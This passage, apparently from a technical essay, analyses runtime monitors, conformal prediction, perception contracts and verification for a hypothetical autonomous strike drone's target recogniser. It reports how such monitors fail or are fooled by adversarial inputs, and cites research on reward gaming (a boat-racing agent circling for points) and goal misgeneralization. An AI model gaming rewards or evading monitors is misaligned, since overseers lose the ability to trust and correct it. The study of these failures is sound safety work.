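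A guard can enforce "no attack while the monitor is signaling a warning" as strictly as it enforces the limit of two attacks. But developers build or tune most monitors with the same sort of data as the detector, so the detector's reliability in a given situation is usually inferred too. Each kind of monitor still offers some guarantee, but these guarantees rest on quite different assumptions.

### Abstaining below a certified threshold

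The 0.90 threshold in the drone's configuration already makes it abstain on low scores. Research on abstention adds a way to choose the threshold to limit selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the system still answers. The share of cases it answers is its coverage.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it classified 92.92 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. To choose a cut-off for accepting images, Gogulapati set aside 1,000 labelled images, counted the accepted images and the errors among them at each candidate cut-off, and computed the highest true error rate plausibly consistent with those counts. A cut-off qualified for a 5 per cent target only if this upper bound was below 5 per cent. The experiment compared 315 rules, and each extra rule added another chance of one passing by luck, so every bound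 had to be stricter.

A cut-off on entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its score over the classes, accepted 84.82 per cent of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05 per cent of those. From these figures, abstaining stopped about 534 of the network's 708 errors but also rejected about 984 correct answers. In the terms used by *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of monitors for vision-based landing, the safety gain is 75 per cent of the errors and the residual hazard is the other 25 per cent. The availability cost, which for a weapon means lost targets, is 11 per cent of the correct answers.

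The guarantee needs a fair amount of data. In the simplest case, with one cut-off fixed in advance and no errors among $m$ accepted examples, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$. Getting this bound below 1 per cent takes at least 299 accepted vehicles, all correctly identified and all from conditions like those of the mission. Gogulapati's guarantee also covers only the error rate over a population of similar images, and does not apply to an individual image or to an arbitrary shift in conditions.

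A correct guarantee can be worthless if it limits a badly chosen average. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) concerns laser detection of cars and limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames. It points out that a system that accepts detections in fewer than, for example, 5 per cent of frames meets a 5 per cent limit even if every accepted detection is wrong. A drone that seldom fires could therefore pass such a test while hitting the wrong object every time it fires.

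Abstention also works less well when the scene changes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested it on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data, and on artificial shifts of increasing severity. The classifiers became "over-confidently wrong" as the shift grew. Abstention then "no longer isolates easy inputs" (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). Better calibration does not fix this. In the first paper, a standard correction made confidence scores match accuracy much more closely on ordinary test images but did not improve abstention, presumably because rescaling the scores hardly changes their order, so a cut-off that keeps the highest-scoring 85 per cent keeps nearly the same images.

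### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another kind of monitor measures how unusual the image is instead of using the score. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. A common method takes the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, which summarise the image, and computes their distance from those of the nearest training example. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit.

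In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from the US Navy and Air Force tested such a monitor on radar images of military vehicles. They trained networks on simulated images of ten vehicle types with heavy artificial noise. They set the monitor to flag about 1 per cent of images like those in training, then showed it simulated images without the noise and real ones from the MSTAR collection. These are the results for the best of the four networks they studied closely.

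| Test images | Number | Flagged | Correct among flagged | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | 1,345 | 91% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 1,345 | 32% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| Real, much steeper angle, two types only | 114 | 96% | 79.8% | 100% (5 images) |

If a weapon held fire on every flagged image in the middle row, it would avoid 96 errors but lose 336 correct identifications. Another 76 errors would still pass, and the error rate would fall only from 12.8 to 8.3 per cent. Oddly, in the top row the monitor flagged nearly all of the images on which the network did best. A less accurate network got only 30 of the 114 steep images right. Its monitor flagged 100 of them, but nine of the 14 that passed were wrong. The monitor flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, so it would be useful for detecting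 a broken sensor. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is no substitute for measuring how well the model performs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem lies in the general approach rather than in any particular method. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes. Distance in its hidden layer therefore shows whether an image is unusual in those features, and a low confidence score shows that the network does not clearly favour one known label. Neither shows whether the object belongs to a known class. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and the distance monitor ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from a known class only 54 per cent of the time, where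 guessing would give 50. A detector trained to tell tanks from lorries may likewise fail to flag a combine harvester as unfamiliar.

They also tried the obvious repairs:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved most detection tests, but cost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions.
- An extra "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in it.
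- Larger models did better, but on a hard test even a very large one, trained on images from across the internet, left an error of over 5 per cent that no distance measure could remove.

The last result shows that detection improves with scale. A detector built in 2026 would probably flag many harvesters that an older one would miss, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

There is a mathematical reason for this. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if some training algorithm $A$ satisfies

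$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D\big(A(S)\big) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } D$$

Here $S$ is a set of $n$ familiar training examples, $D$ is a possible world containing familiar and unfamiliar objects, $R_D$ is the average loss in that world, $H$ is the set of classifiers the algorithm can choose from, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is a number that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough familiar data, the algorithm should perform nearly as well as the best available classifier, whatever unfamiliar objects appear.

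This can fail when, for example, a picture of an inflatable tank is identical to one of a real tank. The best classifier accepts the picture in a world where inflatables are rare and rejects it in one where they are common. The training data contain no inflatables, so the algorithm produces the same classifier for both worlds, and that classifier is far from the best in at least one. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm succeeds in every possible world. For many kinds of model, none succeeds even if familiar and unfamiliar objects never look alike. They also prove that algorithms can succeed in restricted cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

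Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it is less useful to a test authority, which has to know how much data is enough before it signs off.

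### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Developers take $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on. For each, they compute a misfit, for example 1 minus the network's score for the true label. They sort the misfits and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new image $X$, the set $C(X)$ contains every label whose misfit is at most $q$. If $Y$ is the true label, then

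$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 999 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.05$, $q$ is the 950th smallest misfit. If the new vehicle is the same kind of case as the calibration vehicles, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 95 per cent probability of falling in the first 950. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would not change the probabilities. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds for any pre-trained classifier, as *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) notes, although a poor one produces larger sets.

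The guard can use this by allowing an attack only when the set contains "armoured vehicle" and nothing else. It then blocks an attack on a harvester with the set "armoured vehicle, farm machine", or on an object so strange that its set is empty. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the method is fairly good at catching strange inputs this way if it uses a suitable misfit measure. But if designers adapt it to return one label, it can attach very high confidence to the same inputs.

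### What an average leaves open

The 95 per cent is an average over all vehicles. Suppose 2 per cent of them are ambulances, and the set never includes "ambulance" when it should. If the sets are right for 96.9 per cent of everything else, the overall figure is

$$0.98 \times 0.969 + 0.02 \times 0 \approx 0.95$$

and the system keeps its promise while getting every ambulance wrong.

Developers can calibrate each class separately, which gives ambulances their own 95 per cent guarantee. This takes at least 19 labelled ambulances, or 99 for a 99 per cent guarantee. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so "ambulance" goes into every set and the drone never fires, which is at least a safe failure. Like a prohibition, this remedy protects only listed classes. Within a class the guarantee is again an average, so it could hold for white ambulances and fail for all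 the olive-green ones.

The average also covers vehicles the drone would never attack. In the earlier example of a road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them armoured, a 95 per cent guarantee allows 50 wrong sets. If all 50 belong to civilian vehicles and contain only "armoured vehicle", the guard clears attacks on up to 20 armoured vehicles and 50 civilian ones. This is the worst case, and a decent detector would do far better, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

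An extension called conformal risk control can at least limit the error that matters. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, it limits the expected value of any bounded loss that moves in one direction as a setting changes. The designer could define the loss as 1 whenever the guard clears an attack on a civilian vehicle and 0 otherwise, then raise the threshold until the expected loss is at most 0.002. The guard would then clear an average of at most two such attacks per 1,000 vehicles. This requires at least 499 calibration vehicles, even if none produces an error, and still assumes exchangeability.

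### Perception contracts

The proof for the border allowed for any position reading within 15 m of the truth. A perception contract extends this idea to learned components. For each true state $x$, it defines a set $M(x)$ of readings that the recogniser is allowed to give. The contract has two parts, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the reading is always in $M(x)$, for every state and environment the contract covers. Correctness means that the system stays within its limits whenever the readings are in $M(x)$. Together they prove that the system is safe, regardless of how the network works inside.

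In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, using a network to find points on the runway. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and discards those in which the network's errors are too large for the proof. It discarded one region of ordinary brightness because glare from a low sun hid the runway. The aircraft stayed within its limits in 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but exceeded them in eight of ten landings under discarded conditions. For a simulated racing drone, all 20 flights inside the contract's conditions succeeded and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

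That is a good record for predicting when a recogniser can be trusted, but the readings obeyed the contract in only 92.4 per cent of samples for the aircraft and 72.4 per cent for the drone. The proof holds only if the readings always obey the contract, so strictly it does not cover the recogniser on board.

A guard can also use a contract during operation. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) computed from each reading the set of true states that could have produced it, then had a simulated car act on the most dangerous of them. Across three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, the uncorrected car collided or left its lane in 45 of 54 scenarios. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 and made the trips only 2.8 per cent longer. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the computed set, so the contract was false. Miao and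 colleagues learned the contract from data, and it held 91.2 per cent of the time on test data.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes using conformal prediction to get such error bounds, with wider bounds where the network errs more. The bounds hold with a stated confidence, assuming the data are exchangeable.

All these contracts concern quantities such as distance and angle, where a guard can allow for an error by keeping a margin. A label has no such margin, so if a harvester may be a tank, the drone can allow for the error only by not shooting. A useful contract for the target type would have to exclude the error outright, for example "within 500 m in clear daylight, the detector never labels a civilian vehicle as armoured". The guard can check the range and the light, but this leaves the original question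 of whether the detector is right, over a smaller set of conditions. Narrowing the conditions is still worthwhile because it rules out shots at night or from beyond 500 m. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that contracts list assumptions about sensor quality, environment and distribution shift, and that a component report "unknown" when those assumptions fail.

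### A second sensor

Suppose the drone also carries an infrared camera with its own detector, and the guard requires both detectors to report an armoured vehicle. Each wrongly does so for 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. The chance that both are wrong is

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = \Pr(\text{camera wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{infrared wrong} \mid \text{camera wrong})$$

If the errors are independent, the chance that both detectors err on the same vehicle is $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01 per cent. If the infrared detector errs in 30 per cent of the cases where the camera's does, the chance is $0.01 \times 0.3$, or 0.3 per cent. Over 50,000 civilian vehicles, the first rate gives five joint errors and the second gives 150. The second sensor still removes 70 per cent of the false alarms, but a designer who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate joint errors by a factor of 30.

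The detectors' errors coincide when they have a common cause. A harvester is large, angular and hot, so it may resemble a tank in both the camera and infrared images. If one team labelled both training sets, both detectors may have learned the same mistakes. Developers can measure the overlap, but doing so takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 labelled civilian vehicles, the camera's detector would err on about 100. If the infrared detector also erred on 30 of those, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 20 to 40 per cent.

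The cross-check also misses targets that a single detector would find. If each detector finds 70 per cent of the armoured vehicles and their misses are independent, both find only 49 per cent. A designer may therefore prefer to rely on whichever sensor reports less uncertainty, but this works only if each sensor's reported uncertainty tends to be higher when it is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) compared visible-light and infrared drone detectors. The visible-light detector reported higher uncertainty for a badly located drone than for a well-located one in 75 per cent of comparisons. For the infrared detector the figure was 56 per cent, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, although it located drones competitively. Target size did not explain the difference, and the cause is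 unknown.

Sensors that take simple physical measurements may provide a better check. A scanning laser can measure an object's length and height without learned recognition, and a guard could reject any target outside the dimensions of armoured vehicles. That rule would bind the model and protect every bus and motorcycle, but not a harvester the size of a tank.

### A new theatre and an enemy

Moving the drone to another country breaks exchangeability, so the certified thresholds and conformal guarantees no longer hold. An army can restore them by flying the drone unarmed over the new area while people identify what it sees, until it has a new set of 299 or 499 labelled vehicles. Until then, the guard can block attacks outside the region, months and light levels in which developers collected the calibration data. This rule still works after the move because the drone can measure those conditions.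 It doesn't catch shifts that the drone has no instrument to detect, such as the start of the harvest.

An enemy is a bigger problem for these guarantees than a change of scenery, because every average in them assumes that nobody is choosing the cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that careful manipulation of the input may defeat conformal prediction. Physical measurements such as length are harder to fake. A contract holds against an enemy only if its conformance also holds against one. The enemy can also make tanks look strange so that the monitor keeps the weapon idle, just as jamming makes the guard do.

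Some guarantees do hold for arbitrary inputs. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any such guarantee has to either assume some structure in the problem or give up on always acting. PQ learning, a framework from 2020, mostly gives up on always acting. It requires unlabelled examples from the new setting and assumes that a single rule, simple enough to learn, classifies inputs correctly in both the training setting and the new one. Under those conditions, it keeps errors rare by abstaining on inputs the training data cannot settle. It limits how often the system abstains on familiar inputs but, if the new setting is different enough, not how often it abstains there. A drone that never fired in the new theatre could therefore satisfy the guarantee without meeting the army's needs.

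## What training instils that the configuration does not mention

A trained model responds to things that the seven lines of the invented configuration do not mention, such as the ground a vehicle stands on or its place in a column. The operator cannot adjust these responses and usually does not know about them.

### Shortcuts in the detector

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it, as the radar networks did when they used the ground behind a vehicle to identify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how accurately a modern network can identify vehicles from the ground alone. Shaya took the MSTAR images of ten military vehicles and blanked out the middle of each, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network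 still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. Shaya trained networks on two plain scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on held-back images of the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
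|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background lowers accuracy by two points in familiar scenes and raises it by eight in new ones. A buyer who saw only the scores for familiar scenes would therefore choose the network that does worse in the field. Reliance on the background explains only part of the drop in accuracy in new scenes, since the network that saw only the vehicle was still wrong about seven times in ten. Telling 40 civilian models apart is also harder than telling a tank from a lorry, so a drone's detector might not lose this much accuracy. Shaya also found that a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background more than one pretrained on photographs did, although radar pretraining might have been expected to make it rely more on the vehicle.

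No setting in the configuration corrects this, so the remedy has to come from the training data. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used a standard set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 74.9 per cent with those 240 images and 33.4 per cent without them.

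Their method trains a small network on a few hundred hand-marked images to cut out the bird, then fills the hole and pastes birds onto other backgrounds. When the original data contained no exceptions, this raised the worst accuracy to about 92 per cent. The repair is impressive, but it works because the developers already suspected the background. It would not remove a shortcut based on paint or on how crews stow their equipment.

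### Flawed rewards and misplaced goals

A decision component that learns from rewards can acquire an unwanted aim in two ways. In the first, specification gaming, the reward is flawed, and the model finds behaviour that earns it without doing what the designers wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It did not finish the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. A simulator that rewards a drone for every hit on an armoured vehicle could likewise teach it to attack burnt-out hulls, if the simulator counts those hits.

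Designers can fix specification gaming by correcting the reward, once they notice it. Goal misgeneralization is harder to fix because the reward is already correct. The model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an aim that only happened to earn reward in training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their main example, a video game agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward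 did not favour one goal over the other. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels largely solved the problem.

In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training had not distinguished between the two.

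*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal without anyone intending it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it had an expert companion that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a companion that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero, so this agent's competence made its result worse. In unfamiliar conditions, a drone that skilfully pursues the wrong aim is likewise more dangerous than one that becomes clumsy, because it is more likely to hit something.

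A mission longer than those in training can be enough to cause the problem. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields for protection. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters early, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have collected more apples. Training on runs of 100 steps fixed this. A drone trained only on ten-minute missions might behave just as oddly half an hour into the invented one.

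A few exceptions in the training data do not always help as much as they did with the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved why. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the right aim and the wrong one call for different behaviour, and suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level. An agent that always pursues the wrong aim loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so

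$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha$$

Training only finds an agent whose average score is within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, an agent with the wrong aim scores well enough for training to produce it. In two of the three maze games, standard training produced agents with the wrong aim until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished that aim from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

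They also tried training methods that search for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, then train on those. This usually let the agent learn the right aim from far fewer exceptions. The methods failed when such levels were too rare to find, and sometimes when the estimate of the best possible score was wrong. They also need a correct reward in the rare cases, so somebody would have to decide beforehand what a weapon should do then.

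### Seven lines kept and the mission lost

Suppose the commander sends the invented drone to destroy the air-defence vehicle in an armoured column, because friendly helicopters will arrive at 06:45. The developers trained the decision component in simulation and rewarded it only for destroying the air-defence vehicle, so the reward matched the commander's aim. But that vehicle drove last in every simulated column, and the component learned to attack whichever vehicle drove last.

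On the day, the air-defence vehicle is in the middle. At 06:15 the drone destroys the vehicle at the back, an old troop carrier. At 06:17 it destroys the next troop carrier, which is now last. Both are armoured, scored above 0.90, and were inside the box with no listed hospital or civilian nearby. The detector has made no mistake, so a monitor for detector errors finds none. The drone has now used its two attacks, and the guard blocks any further shot. The attack limit, which is the rule that binds most reliably, therefore protects the air-defence vehicle until the helicopters arrive.

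The guard removed the forbidden acts, as it was built to do, but it did not choose among the permitted ones. Let $V(a)$ be the value of an action to the commander. The guard ensures that the action $a$ is in the permitted set $P(w)$, which guarantees only that

$$V(a) \ge \min_{a' \in P(w)} V(a')$$

In words, the result will be no worse than the worst thing the rules allow. The learned model determines everything above that minimum.

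The commander can raise the minimum by permitting less. If the detector has a class for air-defence vehicles and recognises it reliably, either "Air-defence vehicles only" or a hand-written ranking that puts air defence first would have saved this mission. An officer could have read the ranking before launch. But the commander has to foresee a problem to write a line that prevents it, and the component may have learned other preferences. It might wait for vehicles to bunch up, because that made hits more certain in the simulator. On this road they bunch up in a village street, where people indoors are hidden from the camera. Each new line leaves the model less to decide. If the commander permits only one particular vehicle, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the US definition, and there is much less reason to give it a learned decision component.

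Guards that adjust a command instead of blocking it have the same limitation. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual filters "myopic" because they pick the safe command closest to the model's command at that instant, regardless of how this affects the task later.

### Agents that train with a guard

If developers switch the guard on during training, it also affects what the model learns. Hamilton and colleagues studied this effect by training 880 agents in 88 set-ups, with ten random seeds for each. In their main task, a small spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The guard enforces a speed limit that tightens as the two get closer. The agent earns reward for approaching and docking, and in some set-ups it also receives a penalty each time the guard intervenes. The researchers tested the trained agents with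 the guard on and off. The success rates below are for one training algorithm (PPO) and one simplex guard.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with guard on | Success with guard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

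The drop from 0.92 to 0.34 appeared only when the experimenters switched the guard off, so it is not a failure of the guard. These agents had trained with the guard braking for them, and many never learned to brake for themselves. A guard's proof covers such agents as well as any others. The penalty was associated with independence from the guard in three dimensions but only reduced reliance on it in two. Whether an agent became reliant also varied with the random seed.

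Success rates can also hide reliance on a guard. With a different simplex guard, which used a safe set worked out in advance, agents trained without the penalty docked in 85 per cent of two-dimensional runs with the guard on and 83 per cent with it off. But with the guard on, it intervened about 242 times in an average run of 349 steps, and with it off, the agents broke the speed limits about 155 times in 230 steps. They could dock without the guard but could not keep to the speed limits. Agents trained with the penalty broke the limits about once in 703 steps. Without the penalty, nothing in the reward discouraged speeding, and agents trained with neither guard nor penalty sped about as much, so the guard did not cause it.

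This matters for a weapon even if nobody switches its guard off. A wrong braking figure or a position error does the most damage at the edge of the safe set. A model that relies on the guard spends much of its time there, while one that has learned to keep its distance seldom goes near it.

Later work confirms that penalties can teach agents not to rely on the guard, though the choice of algorithm matters. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to steady simulated pendulums and drones with as few control updates as possible, and deducted 100 points each time the guard took over. With the SAC algorithm, the trained agents never triggered the guard. With PPO, the pendulum agent either updated as often as it could or kept triggering the guard. Hamilton and colleagues had found that PPO gained more than SAC from training with a guard, so neither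 result establishes a general rule about algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues design their task model to rely on a separate learned filter. The model earns reward only for the task, and the filter corrects unsafe movements during training and use. In simulation, a walking humanoid robot kept clear of a protected area at a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and retained 97 per cent of its unfiltered task score. Zhang and colleagues state that the filter gives no formal guarantee, so it achieves a small $\varepsilon$ but does not bind.

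### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers may repeat a training procedure and get a different model. A procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

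Two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary images and 51 per cent of the pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. A larger model with far more pretraining cut these figures to 6 and 25 per cent. Even so, two drones with the same configuration and equally good detectors could treat the same harvester differently.

Radar recognisers vary in this way too. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that networks with different parameters relied on background clutter to different degrees. An army choosing between two detectors therefore learns little from comparing their scores on familiar images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that even a high score in new conditions may be accidental. The best available answer is to test each detector in many conditions that resemble the mission, but this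 testing is expensive and never complete.

### A new model under the old settings

The fifth premise was that the model and configuration in use are the ones that were tested. An army that regularly improves its software will keep breaking this premise, which can cause harm even if the new model is no worse. Suppose the developers replace the hypothetical drone's detector with a better one. The rates are again invented, and the road again carries 20 armoured and 980 civilian vehicles.

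| Detector | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Armoured vehicles that pass | Civilian vehicles that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90 | 70% | 0.2% | 14 | about 2 |
| New | 0.90 | 90% | 1% | 18 | about 10 |
| New | 0.97 | 80% | 0.2% | 16 | about 2 |

With the threshold at 0.97, the new detector finds more targets than the old one without raising more false alarms. If staff load last month's configuration, which sets the threshold at 0.90, five times as many civilian vehicles pass the threshold.

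Staff could compare the two detectors' scores before the switch, but they might still miss the difference. D'Amour and colleagues examined two copies of an eye-disease classifier that differed only in random seed. The relation between score and actual disease was nearly identical in the two copies for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth type. A given threshold would therefore have meant much the same for both copies on the training cameras, but not on the fifth type.

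The US Air Force now treats replaceable software as an advantage. On February 24, 2026, a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft made by Anduril, changed its mission software in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Shield AI's Hivemind took over at a set point after takeoff and completed a series of tests, and that Anduril's Lattice then took over and completed the same test points before landing. An Air Force officer called mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat". The service's standard design separates it from the flight software, which handles basic operation and safety, so that contractors can update the mission software without endangering those functions. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* describes the same standard on a second type of aircraft, the YFQ-42A.

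This separation is sound engineering for flight limits, and the X-62A team relied on a similar one, but it does not carry over to rules about targets. Completing the same test points amounts to getting equal test scores, as D'Amour's classifiers did. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) lists mid-mission updates and "initial operational behaviors" as tested, but not target recognition. Neither company has published a comparison of how the two packages flew between the test points.

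The switch also raises the question of whether the safety monitors kept running. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), sees the flight as an example of designing for legal review, and adds that both packages leave the decision to use lethal force to a person. But he describes the independent safety monitors as a feature of Hivemind. If they are part of that package, they may stop running when it is replaced, and any limit that only they enforced would no longer apply. The public accounts do not establish which monitors were running while Lattice was in control. Mako warns that compliance "cannot be assumed" without sustained verification.

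An update that adds good data for some vehicles can make a model worse at recognising others. Radar images of a vehicle change with the angle at which the aircraft looks down. When Shaya's networks had no training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, they recognised certain vehicles 22.4 per cent of the time. When the training data included images of most other vehicles at the test angle, accuracy on those same vehicles was only 9.0 per cent, and the networks mistook most images of them for vehicles they had seen at that angle. Shaya compared separately trained networks, not successive versions of one, and all the vehicles were civilian. Still, an army that updates its image library for enemy tanks but not for local lorries could make its model more likely to mistake the lorries for tanks.

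D'Amour's figures give an idea of how much can change while average accuracy stays the same. If two equally accurate classifiers disagree on 16 per cent of images, replacing one with the other can introduce errors on up to 8 per cent of all images. It also corrects exactly as many errors as it introduces, so the accuracy in the test report does not change.

A guard can enforce part of the fifth premise by itself. Before arming the weapon, it can compute a checksum, a short code derived from the model's entire file, and compare it with the checksum of the version that passed the tests. It can check the configuration the same way and require that staff approved the model and configuration together. "Only the tested model" then becomes a condition the guard measures, so it would catch the technician who installs an updated detector after the tests.

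The army then has to repeat the tests for every update. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.2 per cent, testers must run it on at least 1,497 civilian vehicles typical of the mission without a single false alarm. Commanders could also specify the false-alarm rate they will accept and let the testers work out the threshold for each detector. The commander's setting would then mean the same thing when the model changes, as long as conditions on the road still resemble those in the test.

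## Building the rule into the network

A guard checks the network's outputs without changing the network. Developers can also try to make the network itself incapable of breaking a rule. They can prove that a trained network never breaks the rule, add a final layer that corrects any output that would break it, or penalise violations during training.

### Proving something about every input

Testing shows how a network behaves on the test inputs. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a range $X$:

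$$f_\theta(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where $Y$ contains the outputs that the rule allows. The software looks for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds over the whole range. If it finds one, engineers have an exact input on which the network breaks the rule. It can also run out of time, which settles nothing.

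The search is feasible because many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple operation called ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Take an invented network with one input $x$ between 0 and 3 and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, 2-x)$$

and suppose the rule requires $y \le 4$. The first term is at most 3 and the second at most 2, so a quick bound gives 5, which is not good enough. The software then splits the range at $x = 2$. Below 2, the terms add up to exactly 2. Above 2, the second term is 0 and $y = x$, which is at most 3. The rule holds on both sides, so it holds everywhere.

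With 300 such operations there could be $2^{300}$ cases, and no known method is fast on every network. In practice, most cases can be ruled out early. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that after splitting on about a tenth of the operations, the software could often handle the rest without further splitting.

### Networks that receive physical quantities

Katz and colleagues tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces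 of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.
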